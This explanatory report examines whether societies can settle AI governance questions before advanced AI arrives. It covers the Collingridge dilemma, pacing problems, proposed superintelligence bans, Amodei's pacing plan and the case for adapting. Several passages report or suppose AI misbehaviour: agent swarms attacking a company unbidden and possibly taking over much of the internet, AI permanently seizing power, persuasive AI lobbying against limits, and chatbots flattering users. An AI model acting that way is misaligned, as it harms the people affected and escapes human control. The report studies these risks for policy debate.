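# Public readiness for advanced AI: can a society settle contested technology questions before the technology arrives?

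## What it means to settle a technology question in time

Individuals cannot settle on their own whether a society should allow a new technology, who may use it, and on what conditions. Over the past fifty years countries have argued about these questions for fertility treatment, genetically modified crops, the cloning of animals and people, and changes to the DNA of human embryos, and they are now arguing about them for artificial intelligence (AI). Public readiness for advanced AI means, roughly, how far a society has worked out what it will permit before more capable systems come into use. It is uncertain whether any society can do this, and the main difficulty is timing. People have little evidence to judge a technology by until they use it. Once they do, firms, jobs and habits depend on it, and it is much harder to stop or redirect.

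### Four tests of a settled question

A technology question can be "settled" in at least four senses: people broadly agree on the answer; a legislature, court or regulator has made a binding rule; the people bound by the rule obey it; and the rule lasts after the technology improves or more people want it. A question is fully settled only when all four conditions are met. The rule may permit the practice or forbid it. None of the conditions has to be met perfectly; the law of theft, for example, is settled even though some people steal.

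An invented case shows how a country can have some of the four without the others. Suppose chemists announce a pill that replaces a night's sleep. Four adults in five tell pollsters they find it unnatural, parliament bans its sale, and nobody breaks the ban for ten years. But the pill works only one night in three and makes people sick, so hardly anyone wants it. Then a better pill appears abroad. Nurses and lorry drivers order it by post, prosecutors stop bringing cases, and parliament replaces the ban with a licence. The country had agreement and a rule from the start. Its ten years of compliance proved little, because hardly anyone wanted to break the ban, and the rule lasted only until there was real demand for the pill.

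The tests measure whether a decision held, not whether it was right. A bad rule can last because a small group defends it, and a parliament that repeals a ban after ten years of evidence may have learned from that evidence.

### Demonstration, arrival and wide use

"Before the technology arrives" can refer to three different deadlines. The earliest is the first demonstration that the technology is possible, as the birth of Dolly the sheep was for cloning from an adult animal's cell. The second is arrival, when the technology works well enough to use outside the laboratory. The last is wide use, which may never happen.

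The means of control differ at each stage. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article covering some forty years of experience, finds that societies have tended to manage the risks of scientific research more effectively than those of technologies already on the market. Public agencies fund much of the research and can attach conditions to the money. Researchers form small, well-connected groups, and governments can halt a line of experiments while experts assess it. After deployment, regulators often have to act when products already have customers and defenders. However, people know least about a technology at the research stage, and some of the apparent successes may have been luck, according to the article.

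On this reasoning, the best time to decide seems to be between a technology's demonstration and its arrival, when people know it is possible but few livelihoods depend on it yet. The length of that interval varies a great deal from one technology to another.

AI does not fit these stages well. The same article lists it with cloning and nanotechnology as a "weakly defined" technology, meaning that one name covers many activities with different risks. A law on "AI" may apply both to chatbots people use every day and to systems no one has built. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a particular capability has arrived than whether AI as a whole has.

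### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of the timing problem comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early on, when people can still control a technology, they cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

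This is two problems, one of information and one of power. The information problem arises because many of a technology's effects appear only after firms build it into products, people buy the products, and everyone adjusts their behaviour. The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki gives the example of the internet, which began as an American defence project, became a means of spreading information freely, and later gave hostile states and other groups a tool for disinformation. Neither governments nor the public foresaw that sequence, and studying the early network more closely would hardly have revealed it.

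The power problem arises because once a technology is in use, many people have reason to resist changing it. Companies have invested in it, workers have trained to use it, and customers have reorganised their lives around it. By then, a government may know exactly what it would like to change but lack the political strength or the money to do so.

The main contribution of *Social Control of Technological Risks* is to show that the two problems vary independently. A new factory process may be unfamiliar while its pollutants are well known, so regulators know early on what to look for. Nuclear power was the reverse. Engineers could not confidently calculate the chance of a rare catastrophe, but a few competent organisations ran the plants, nearly everyone feared an accident, and strict safety rules met little opposition in principle. The article therefore rejects the extreme reading of Collingridge,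 that control always comes too early or too late. Governments did eventually make cars cleaner, although car makers had already put millions of dirty ones on the road. Such late control counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. The article states this condition for the natural environment, but it applies just as well elsewhere.

Its list of hard cases gives less reason for optimism about AI. Risks are hardest to foresee where a technology provides a general capability and the harm depends on what people choose to do with it. Such risks are also hard to control, because a rule aimed at the technology also restricts harmless uses, while a rule aimed at conduct has to cover a great many people. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that rivalry between states adds to the difficulty. Governments that treat AI as a matter of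 national security write laws to gain an advantage over competitors, which distorts what each country could learn from the others' rules. If that is right, part of the power problem exists before the technology has any domestic users.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes this point in arguing for early regulation. The rest of his work is largely about keeping decisions easy to correct, but Genus and Stirling complain that scholars engage with it much less often than they cite the dilemma.

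Collingridge wrote about harmful consequences, which take time to appear, but some objections to a technology do not depend on its consequences. A person who believes it is wrong in itself to clone a human being needs no data on side effects to reach that view. The lack of early information should therefore be less of a problem for moral questions than for questions of risk, although experience may change moral views too.

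### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

Worry about slow institutions long predates Collingridge. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed the hypothesis of cultural lag. He divided culture into a material part (tools, factories, houses, raw materials) and an "adaptive" part, the customs, beliefs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to material conditions. The two depend on each other, so when the material part changes first, as Ogburn thought it usually did in modern times, a period of maladjustment follows. His opening example was American forestry. Cutting freely made sense while forests were plentiful and settlers few, but the habit persisted after population and industry had grown, and a serious conservation policy began only in the first decade of the twentieth century. Ogburn put the lag at 25 years or more.

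That figure depends on a judgement about when conservation *ought* to have begun, and Ogburn admitted that this date was hard to fix. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the idea, critics attacked the concept as subjective, and it stayed popular partly because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something. The criticism is fair, because anyone who says that law or opinion lags has already decided where it should be. Ogburn allowed that a society might adapt before a material change, but he thought this would take a great deal of planning, prediction and control.

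The pacing problem is a narrower and more recent claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) describes gridlocked legislatures, regulators stuck with old rules, and very slow courts. As a result, outdated frameworks govern some problems, and others have no effective oversight. Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy rules in the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Their drafters describe the technology as it stands, and when it changes, the wording no longer fits the new practice.

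The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma and cultural lag are different ideas, though writers often conflate them. Demos Helsinki, for one, treats pacing as another name for Collingridge's problem. A parliament that could legislate overnight would have no pacing problem, but its members still would not know what a new technology was going to do, so the information half of the Collingridge dilemma would remain. Cultural lag does not require continuing rapid change, since family customs or employment law could still fail to fit a machine that had stayed the same for thirty years after its introduction. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) sensibly describes the pacing problem in AI as compounding the Collingridge dilemma, because slow institutions use up whatever time there was for acting early.

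"Pacing" covers several delays. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, records three that participants described at its discussions: governance moves more slowly than AI capabilities, safety research moves more slowly than capabilities research, and technical standards take too long to write (four to five years for one on managing AI risk). *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in robots and other physical machines, separates deployment from the later points when a state can see the effects, respond to them, and adjust who gains and who loses. A remedy for one delay may do nothing for another. Faster legislation, for instance, would not help a government that cannot yet see what is happening in its factories.

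### Does the law really lag?

Some legal scholars think the image of a race between law and technology is too crude. Lyria Bennett Moses of the University of New South Wales has made the case most carefully. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she observes that people who say law cannot "keep up" rarely define what that would mean, and that most new technology creates no need to catch up. The law of murder applies whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she adds that the metaphor wrongly treats law and technology as two objects at measurable points on one track. She recalls the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes mocking a justice of the peace who felt unable to decide one farmer's suit against another for breaking a butter churn because he knew of no law of churns. The ordinary law on damage to someone's goods covered the dispute.

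In place of one general lag she finds four kinds of legal problem:

- A new practice may call for a special law to ban, restrict or encourage it.
- Existing rules may apply uncertainly. After in vitro fertilisation separated the woman who supplies the egg from the woman who carries the child, a rule about a child's "mother" could refer to either.
- A rule may cover too much or too little for its purpose. American disability law, as it stood when she wrote, protected workers with a present impairment and perhaps not those whose genes merely put them at risk of one.
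- A rule may rest on a premise that no longer holds.

Lawmakers can sometimes fix such problems easily. The American federal rules on what litigants must hand over to each other, drafted in the 1930s, listed documents, books and photographs, and a 1970 amendment added computer data. In *Runaway Technology*, Fairfield goes further, arguing that law can keep up with technology and is often well ahead of it.

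Anyone who says that AI operates in a legal vacuum should have to answer this objection, but it doesn't remove most of the problem this report examines. Existing law can determine who pays when a new machine injures someone, but it seldom settles whether a society wants to allow human cloning, heritable changes to an embryo's DNA, or the building of AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. Those questions belong to the first item on Bennett Moses's list. She also accepts that drafters cannot avoid some uncertainty, because nobody can write a rule that anticipates an unforeseen invention, so Collingridge's information problem remains.

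### Two positions and what divides them

One broad position is that a society should decide first, or slow the technology down until it can. A related academic idea is "anticipatory governance", which David Guston, according to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), defines as a society's capacity to manage emerging technologies while that is still possible. The other broad position is that a society should adapt as the technology arrives and correct harms as they appear. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) defends a strong version of this position for AI. He argues that general rules on fraud, injury and contract already apply, and that legislators who act early have to guess how the technology will develop, so their rules protect established firms and then prove hard to update. He accepts some new law, but thinks it should be rare, modest and general.

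Both camps can accept the Collingridge dilemma, but each relies on a different half of it. Those who would decide first worry that if society waits, the technology will have too many defenders (the power problem). Those who would adapt worry that early rules are made in ignorance (the information problem). The camps also differ in their values, but much of the dispute depends on four questions of fact.

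Deciding early achieves little beyond delay if bans collapse as soon as a product works, though the delay may be worth having. If people who feared a technology come to accept it after living with it, their early verdict may have reflected unfamiliarity. They may also accept it because they now depend on it, in which case their acceptance is weaker support for the adapters. A society that decides in advance has arguments but very little experience to go on, so its success depends largely on whether discussion can move people towards a common view. It also needs to decide in time, since even a sound procedure is of no use if it takes ten years and the technology takes two. Fast progress in AI would be a problem for the adapters too, because courts and legislatures need time to notice a harm and respond to it.

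## The case for deciding first, or slowing AI to make time

People who want to hold AI back ask for two different things. Some say developers should not build certain systems until the public has agreed to them. Others expect the systems to come anyway and want legislatures, courts and voters to have enough time to work out how to handle them. A slowdown would satisfy both groups, and many people belong to both, but the two requests need different arguments and face different objections.

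### Consent before construction

The best-known text on the consent side is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". By late July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

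The two conditions are independent, so the prohibition would stand if every expert judged a superintelligence safe but most people still did not want it. Not all the signatories seem to read the text that way. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, said it was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His description fits the scientific condition much better than the public one.

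The case for requiring consent before a technology arrives has four premises, each open to challenge: some of the technology's effects are irreversible, the people who bear the risk have a claim to be asked, groups with a stake in a technology form to defend it once it exists, and a decision made in advance can be kept in force.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Correcting mistakes afterwards is sensible only if someone is still able to correct them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) write that humanity could probably survive most of the catastrophes people fear from AI, including new biological weapons and economic upheaval. Their exception is a system that permanently takes power away from people, because nobody could then repair the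 error. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants and other hazards to guard against risks hundreds of times less likely.

The 10% comes from expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Their answers are good evidence that many specialists are worried, but much weaker evidence of how likely such an outcome is, because the respondents had no past cases to estimate from.

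Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even roughly right, a halt lasting decades would result in a great many preventable deaths.

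Supporters of a prohibition reply that medicine does not need superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use and exempt AI built for a specific application, such as self-driving cars. Nobody knows how much of the hoped-for medical benefit such narrow systems could provide. One can also argue that future generations would still get the cures after a delay, but not after extinction. This does not help people who are ill now.

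### Who has to agree

Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, complains that AI companies have never asked humanity whether it accepts the systems they are building. The complaint has some force because buying decisions cannot substitute for consent. People who distrust a new drug can refuse to take it, but they would face the risks of superintelligence whether or not they used it, even in a country with no AI companies and no vote on what companies elsewhere do.

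A society's consent is much harder to define. The Statement does not define "strong public buy-in". It leaves open whether the relevant public is American or global, what share of it must agree, whether a poll would be enough or a vote is needed, and who would announce that the condition had been met. The description of what the public would be consenting to also varies slightly. The Statement's website describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's announcement uses "most".

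The institute's own polling illustrates the problem. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on its safety, and that 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. But a person may want more regulation without opposing the race, and some respondents may have had no view. The people who wrote the condition overstated what their poll showed, and a government that wanted to lift the prohibition could do the same to claim public support.

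In the Statement's defence, a single sentence meant for thousands of people to sign cannot set out voting rules, and democracies routinely bind minorities who voted against a decision. A legislature could choose a test for public agreement, such as a referendum or a vote in two successive parliaments. Legislators would then argue over what counts as agreement, and AI companies and their opponents would probably each push for the test they expected to win.

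### Interests that form after arrival

The third premise is Collingridge's power problem applied to AI. Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, describes how it might develop in *The Closing Window* (2026). As businesses, armies and households come to rely on AI, the immediate drawbacks of restraint become more obvious to them. Investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that the technology will keep improving. Some users grow attached to AI companions. Company leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and can expect large personal rewards from building it, so Barnett expects them to lobby against limits, perhaps with the help of persuasive AI systems.

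Public support that grows after AI arrives may partly reflect this dependence, but people would also know more by then. A patient whose illness an AI system diagnosed correctly has a new reason to support the technology, so it would be unfair to call her support mere dependence. Experience with AI could also hurt the companies, since Barnett notes that job losses or misuse could turn people against it. He classes company influence as reversible and society's dependence as difficult to reverse, so even on his account the power problem is a matter of degree.

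It is too late for the premise to be of much use for AI in general, because AI already has investors, lobbyists and attached users. The premise applies more strongly to superintelligence, which has investors but no customers yet.

### Whether rivals would stop

Deciding in advance achieves little if other countries ignore the decision. Molecular biologists agreed to pause some of their own experiments in 1974, but a halt to advanced AI would have to bind wealthy companies and rival states. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement to try to show that such a halt is technically possible.

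Their plan would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The coalition would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that developers could not train new models with as much computation as they had already used by 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the limit. People could continue using existing models.

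The rules would depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers.

The coalition would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They argue that without restrictions, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller chip clusters, because better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. On that trend, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. A breakthrough could force a larger drop. They cite an estimate that the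 transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending it, including a field of safety research with years of success, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Leaders could add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues do not list public agreement as a condition, although they present their draft as a way of carrying out the Statement.

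They do not claim that rivals would stop voluntarily. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. They also concede that under the agreement the United States would lose its lead, secrets could be exposed to foreign inspectors, and governments would gain powers they might abuse, though they think a race would concentrate power far more. They say the political will for the agreement does not exist, so they have shown at most that the rule could work if the major powers wanted it.

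The argument that states will not want to slow AI is usually framed as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets it out for two states deciding whether to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in every cognitive field. With illustrative scores, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had raced.

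Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a score of 2 for a mutual race is too high, because a race makes nuclear instability, preventive war and loss of control more likely. They lower it to 1, but a state whose rival is racing still does better to race, since holding back scores 0. Their case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that a state's conduct affects what its rival does. If restraint, treaties and threats can change the rival's choice, neither side should treat a race as inevitable. They mention but set aside the possibility that a shared catastrophe would be worse than losing to a rival. The score for a mutual race would then fall below 0, and a state facing a racing rival would do better to hold back. They remain unsure what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race.

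### Politics cannot run at any speed

People who only want more time can rely on the claim behind the pacing problem, that there is a limit to how fast societies can make collective decisions. This is a weaker claim than that the public should hold a veto. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody can speed up lawmaking, public deliberation or cultural change at will. Progress in machine learning will not by itself produce a treaty between the United States and China, or stop people from gradually handing decisions to AI because each step suits them individually. A race also encourages developers to keep secrets, which leaves the public with less to discuss. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that language models can improve political deliberation, so AI might help somewhat, but they do not expect it to remove the limit.

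In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate what might happen if technology far exceeded this limit by imagining that everything discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived within ten years. In this scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

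The harm in this scenario comes from technology speeding up while human deliberation does not. If people also thought and negotiated ten times faster, the same events would happen sooner. Since they cannot, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Societies usually learn to govern a technology by trying a rule, seeing it fail and replacing it, sometimes over a generation. That method breaks down if the technology changes several times before anyone has judged the first rule. The law also requires some delay. The American drug regulator must give at least 15 days' notice before its advisers meet, which may help explain why they considered Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

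All this depends on a forecast by MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think AI that can replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years, though they expect less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. They don't claim that fast progress would be worse than slow progress. They advise preparing, for instance by starting now to build institutions for questions that have none, such as the rights of digital beings. So their argument supports deciding some questions early as much as it supports slowing the technology down.

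A common objection is that society would waste the extra time. Amodei raised it about the 2023 proposals to pause AI. He says a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act independently, and studying them to make later systems safe was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks 2026 models are good enough research subjects to make a slowdown worthwhile.

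That answers the objection for safety research, but less fully for politics, where the obstacle is often a lack of interest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Such institutions would need more than an extra year; someone would also have to persuade them to use it to work on the problem. A legislature that ignores a question while the technology is distant may ignore it for longer if the technology is delayed. The case for slowing AI is therefore much stronger when a government also sets a date for a decision or begins a public inquiry.

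### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a slowdown of his own for two reasons. First, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was starting to happen across the industry. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet.

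"Pacing the frontier", a phrase that is also the name of an open letter to which the essay links, does not mean stopping. Amodei asked for three things:

- Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that someone could check what the companies claimed. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition between them made agreement legally difficult.
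- Democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and he welcomed the time this would give for public deliberation. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he argued that companies should set standards together without waiting for legislation, because laws take time to pass and AI advances quickly.

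Other AI leaders responded warmly but committed to little. Outlook India reports in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from public release. That would leave companies with stronger systems than the public could examine, which is a poor basis for public deliberation.

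Governments were less receptive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. That reaction is weak evidence that China would refuse an equal halt, because Amodei's plan also included keeping advanced chips from China.

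On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for a law: risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the speed limit would require a company with a much more capable new model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Under the pacing principle, regulators could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no figures for those levels.

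Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying the main phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and starting to test a 14-day version of the waiting period, as Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). Diario TI notes that Amodei presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

These delays are much shorter than the year or two he had hoped to gain. It would take four to six waits of 60 to 90 days to add up to a year, and only if the companies made no other progress in the meantime. Six weeks may be enough to fix a security flaw, but it is too short for any parliament to debate superintelligence seriously and pass a law.

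Companies that ask for a slower race also stand to gain from one. Amodei writes that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which an outsider trying to catch up might read as a promise to keep the leaders ahead. Alberto mentions readers who took the September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. The listing took place in November, the same month the company released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. OpenAI also kept releasing models. Both companies said they meant to moderate the pace of their work, not to stop it.

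A company with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and delaying training puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals keep going. Checking what companies do is a better response to the suspicion. The early evidence is mixed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise of employee-like access but finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

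### An option that may expire

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett mainly argues that a government that is unsure about all this and waits for the danger to become clear may be unable to restrain AI later. Restraint is far easier before a model is trained than after. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors can find, but a handful of chips can run the model once it exists. A government also can't prove to a rival that it has deleted a dangerous model, because training leaves many copies and the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

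Barnett lists fifteen developments that could weaken or destroy a government's ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Developments in Barnett's list |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or large gains from running models for longer; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can operate without people |
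| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread across many small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a major change in relations between states |
| Reversible | Cheating on chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

His estimates of how fast training methods improve range from a factor of 3 to 60 a year, so the time available is very uncertain. He also thinks nobody will be able to see the point of no return in advance. He therefore recommends cheap measures that keep the option open, such as tracking where chips go, keeping chip manufacturing in a few places, and developing ways to monitor how chips are used. None of these would stop AI development now.

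The argument depends on a deadline nobody can see, so it gives no guidance about when action is too early. Someone could have made it in 2020 and could make it again in 2035. The ratings are also one researcher's judgement, and he helped write the draft agreement, so the two works do not independently confirm each other. Even so, his practical advice is easier to defend than a halt, because a government can want the ability to restrain AI without having decided to do so. Chip tracking would also have some value for people who expect to adapt, since they may one day need to stop a harm.

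### Where the two views part

People on both sides could vote for the same waiting period next year and then disagree about what should end it. Suppose that after two years, evaluators are satisfied that a new system is safe, but most of the public still does not want it. A regulator following Amodei's principles would let the company go ahead, perhaps with conditions. Under a strict reading of the Statement, the prohibition would stay in place because the public had used the time to decide against the system.

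Some politicians would go further than the Statement. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by promoting his bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise about safety.

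Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, he and the signatories of the Statement disagree mostly about whether China and others would comply, and better verification could narrow that disagreement. Mowshowitz presumes Amodei would not. In that case, he and the signatories disagree about whether the public should be able to refuse the technology altogether, and a longer delay would not bring them closer.

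## The case for adapting as the technology arrives

People who favor adjusting to AI after it arrives usually accept that the public should have a say. But they doubt that anyone can judge a technology well before people have lived with it, and if a society wrongly rejects one in advance, it may never discover the mistake.

### Forecasting the effects

Forecasters can correctly predict what a technology will be able to do and still misjudge what people will do with it. In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI's development up to 2026. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, his technical predictions proved remarkably accurate, but his predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, as he later conceded. They add that "AI psychosis", a harm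 they link to chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people expected had not materialised.

Technical knowledge may cover too little of the question. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that experts who disagree about whether AGI will transform society differ mainly in their beliefs about history and technological change, which engineering skill cannot settle. They recall the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction in the early twentieth century and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

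Poor foresight is not by itself a reason to permit a technology, because the effects nobody foresees include harms. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI is not a normal technology, partly because its abilities surprise even its developers. He thinks this justifies government limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor describe his view in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute. To resist his conclusion, supporters of adapting also need the premise that trying a technology is a good way to find out what it does.

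### Learning by trial

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic argument for that premise in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He attacked a principle he called trial without error, under which nobody may try something new until they have shown it will do no harm. People learn about most harms by trying things, so the principle prevents them from getting the knowledge it requires. He also thought danger and safety often come together. A jogger is more likely to have a heart attack during a run than while sitting still, but regular running lowers the overall risk, and a rule based only on the risk during a run would forbid jogging.

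Wildavsky thought prevention suited dangers that people already understand. He preferred resilience for the rest. Resilience is the ability to cope with a danger after it appears, and it depends on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and skilled people.

A tool's errors can stay hidden until it is used. The software company Epic made a hospital tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Old records include that information, but a new patient's record doesn't until a doctor has already suspected sepsis and prescribed the drugs.

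Real-world use exposed the fault, but patients with undetected sepsis bore the risk, and probably few of them knew they were in a test. A supervised trial in one hospital might have found the same error with less harm to patients. Wildavsky's argument is compatible with such trials, because he objected to requiring proof of safety before any trial.

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer turned this argument into a rule for governments. He argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, unless opponents can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Governments can deal with other problems as they appear. His main precedent is the commercial internet, which developed in the United States without a general duty to seek approval before launching a service. Demos Helsinki uses the internet as its example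 of harm that nobody foresaw. Both accounts can be true, but disinformation is a difficult case for Thierer because governments noticed it years ago and still have no agreed way to correct it.

### Benefits that nobody misses

When a government bans a useful product, the people who would have benefited usually never find out, so they are less likely to complain than the victims of a harmful product it approved. Wildavsky and Thierer argue that this biases governments towards refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost when a policy restricts access to AI.

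Such a loss could have happened with encryption. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" so that it could read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually reversed these restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor write, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the controls had stayed, few people would have known that they were missing these services.

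The example also slightly weakens the case for adapting, because the country corrected an early restriction that turned out to be wrong, which shows that early rules do not always become permanent. Successful bans have invisible benefits too, because nobody can identify the people a prevented disaster would have killed.

A rule can also do damage by fixing categories too soon. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk". It would put the same burden on a system that decides claims and on one that only reads the text on scanned forms. But they do not think regulation generally holds technology back. In 2016, new American rules for small drones set out what companies and pilots could do, and registrations rose rapidly afterwards.

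### How institutions have coped before

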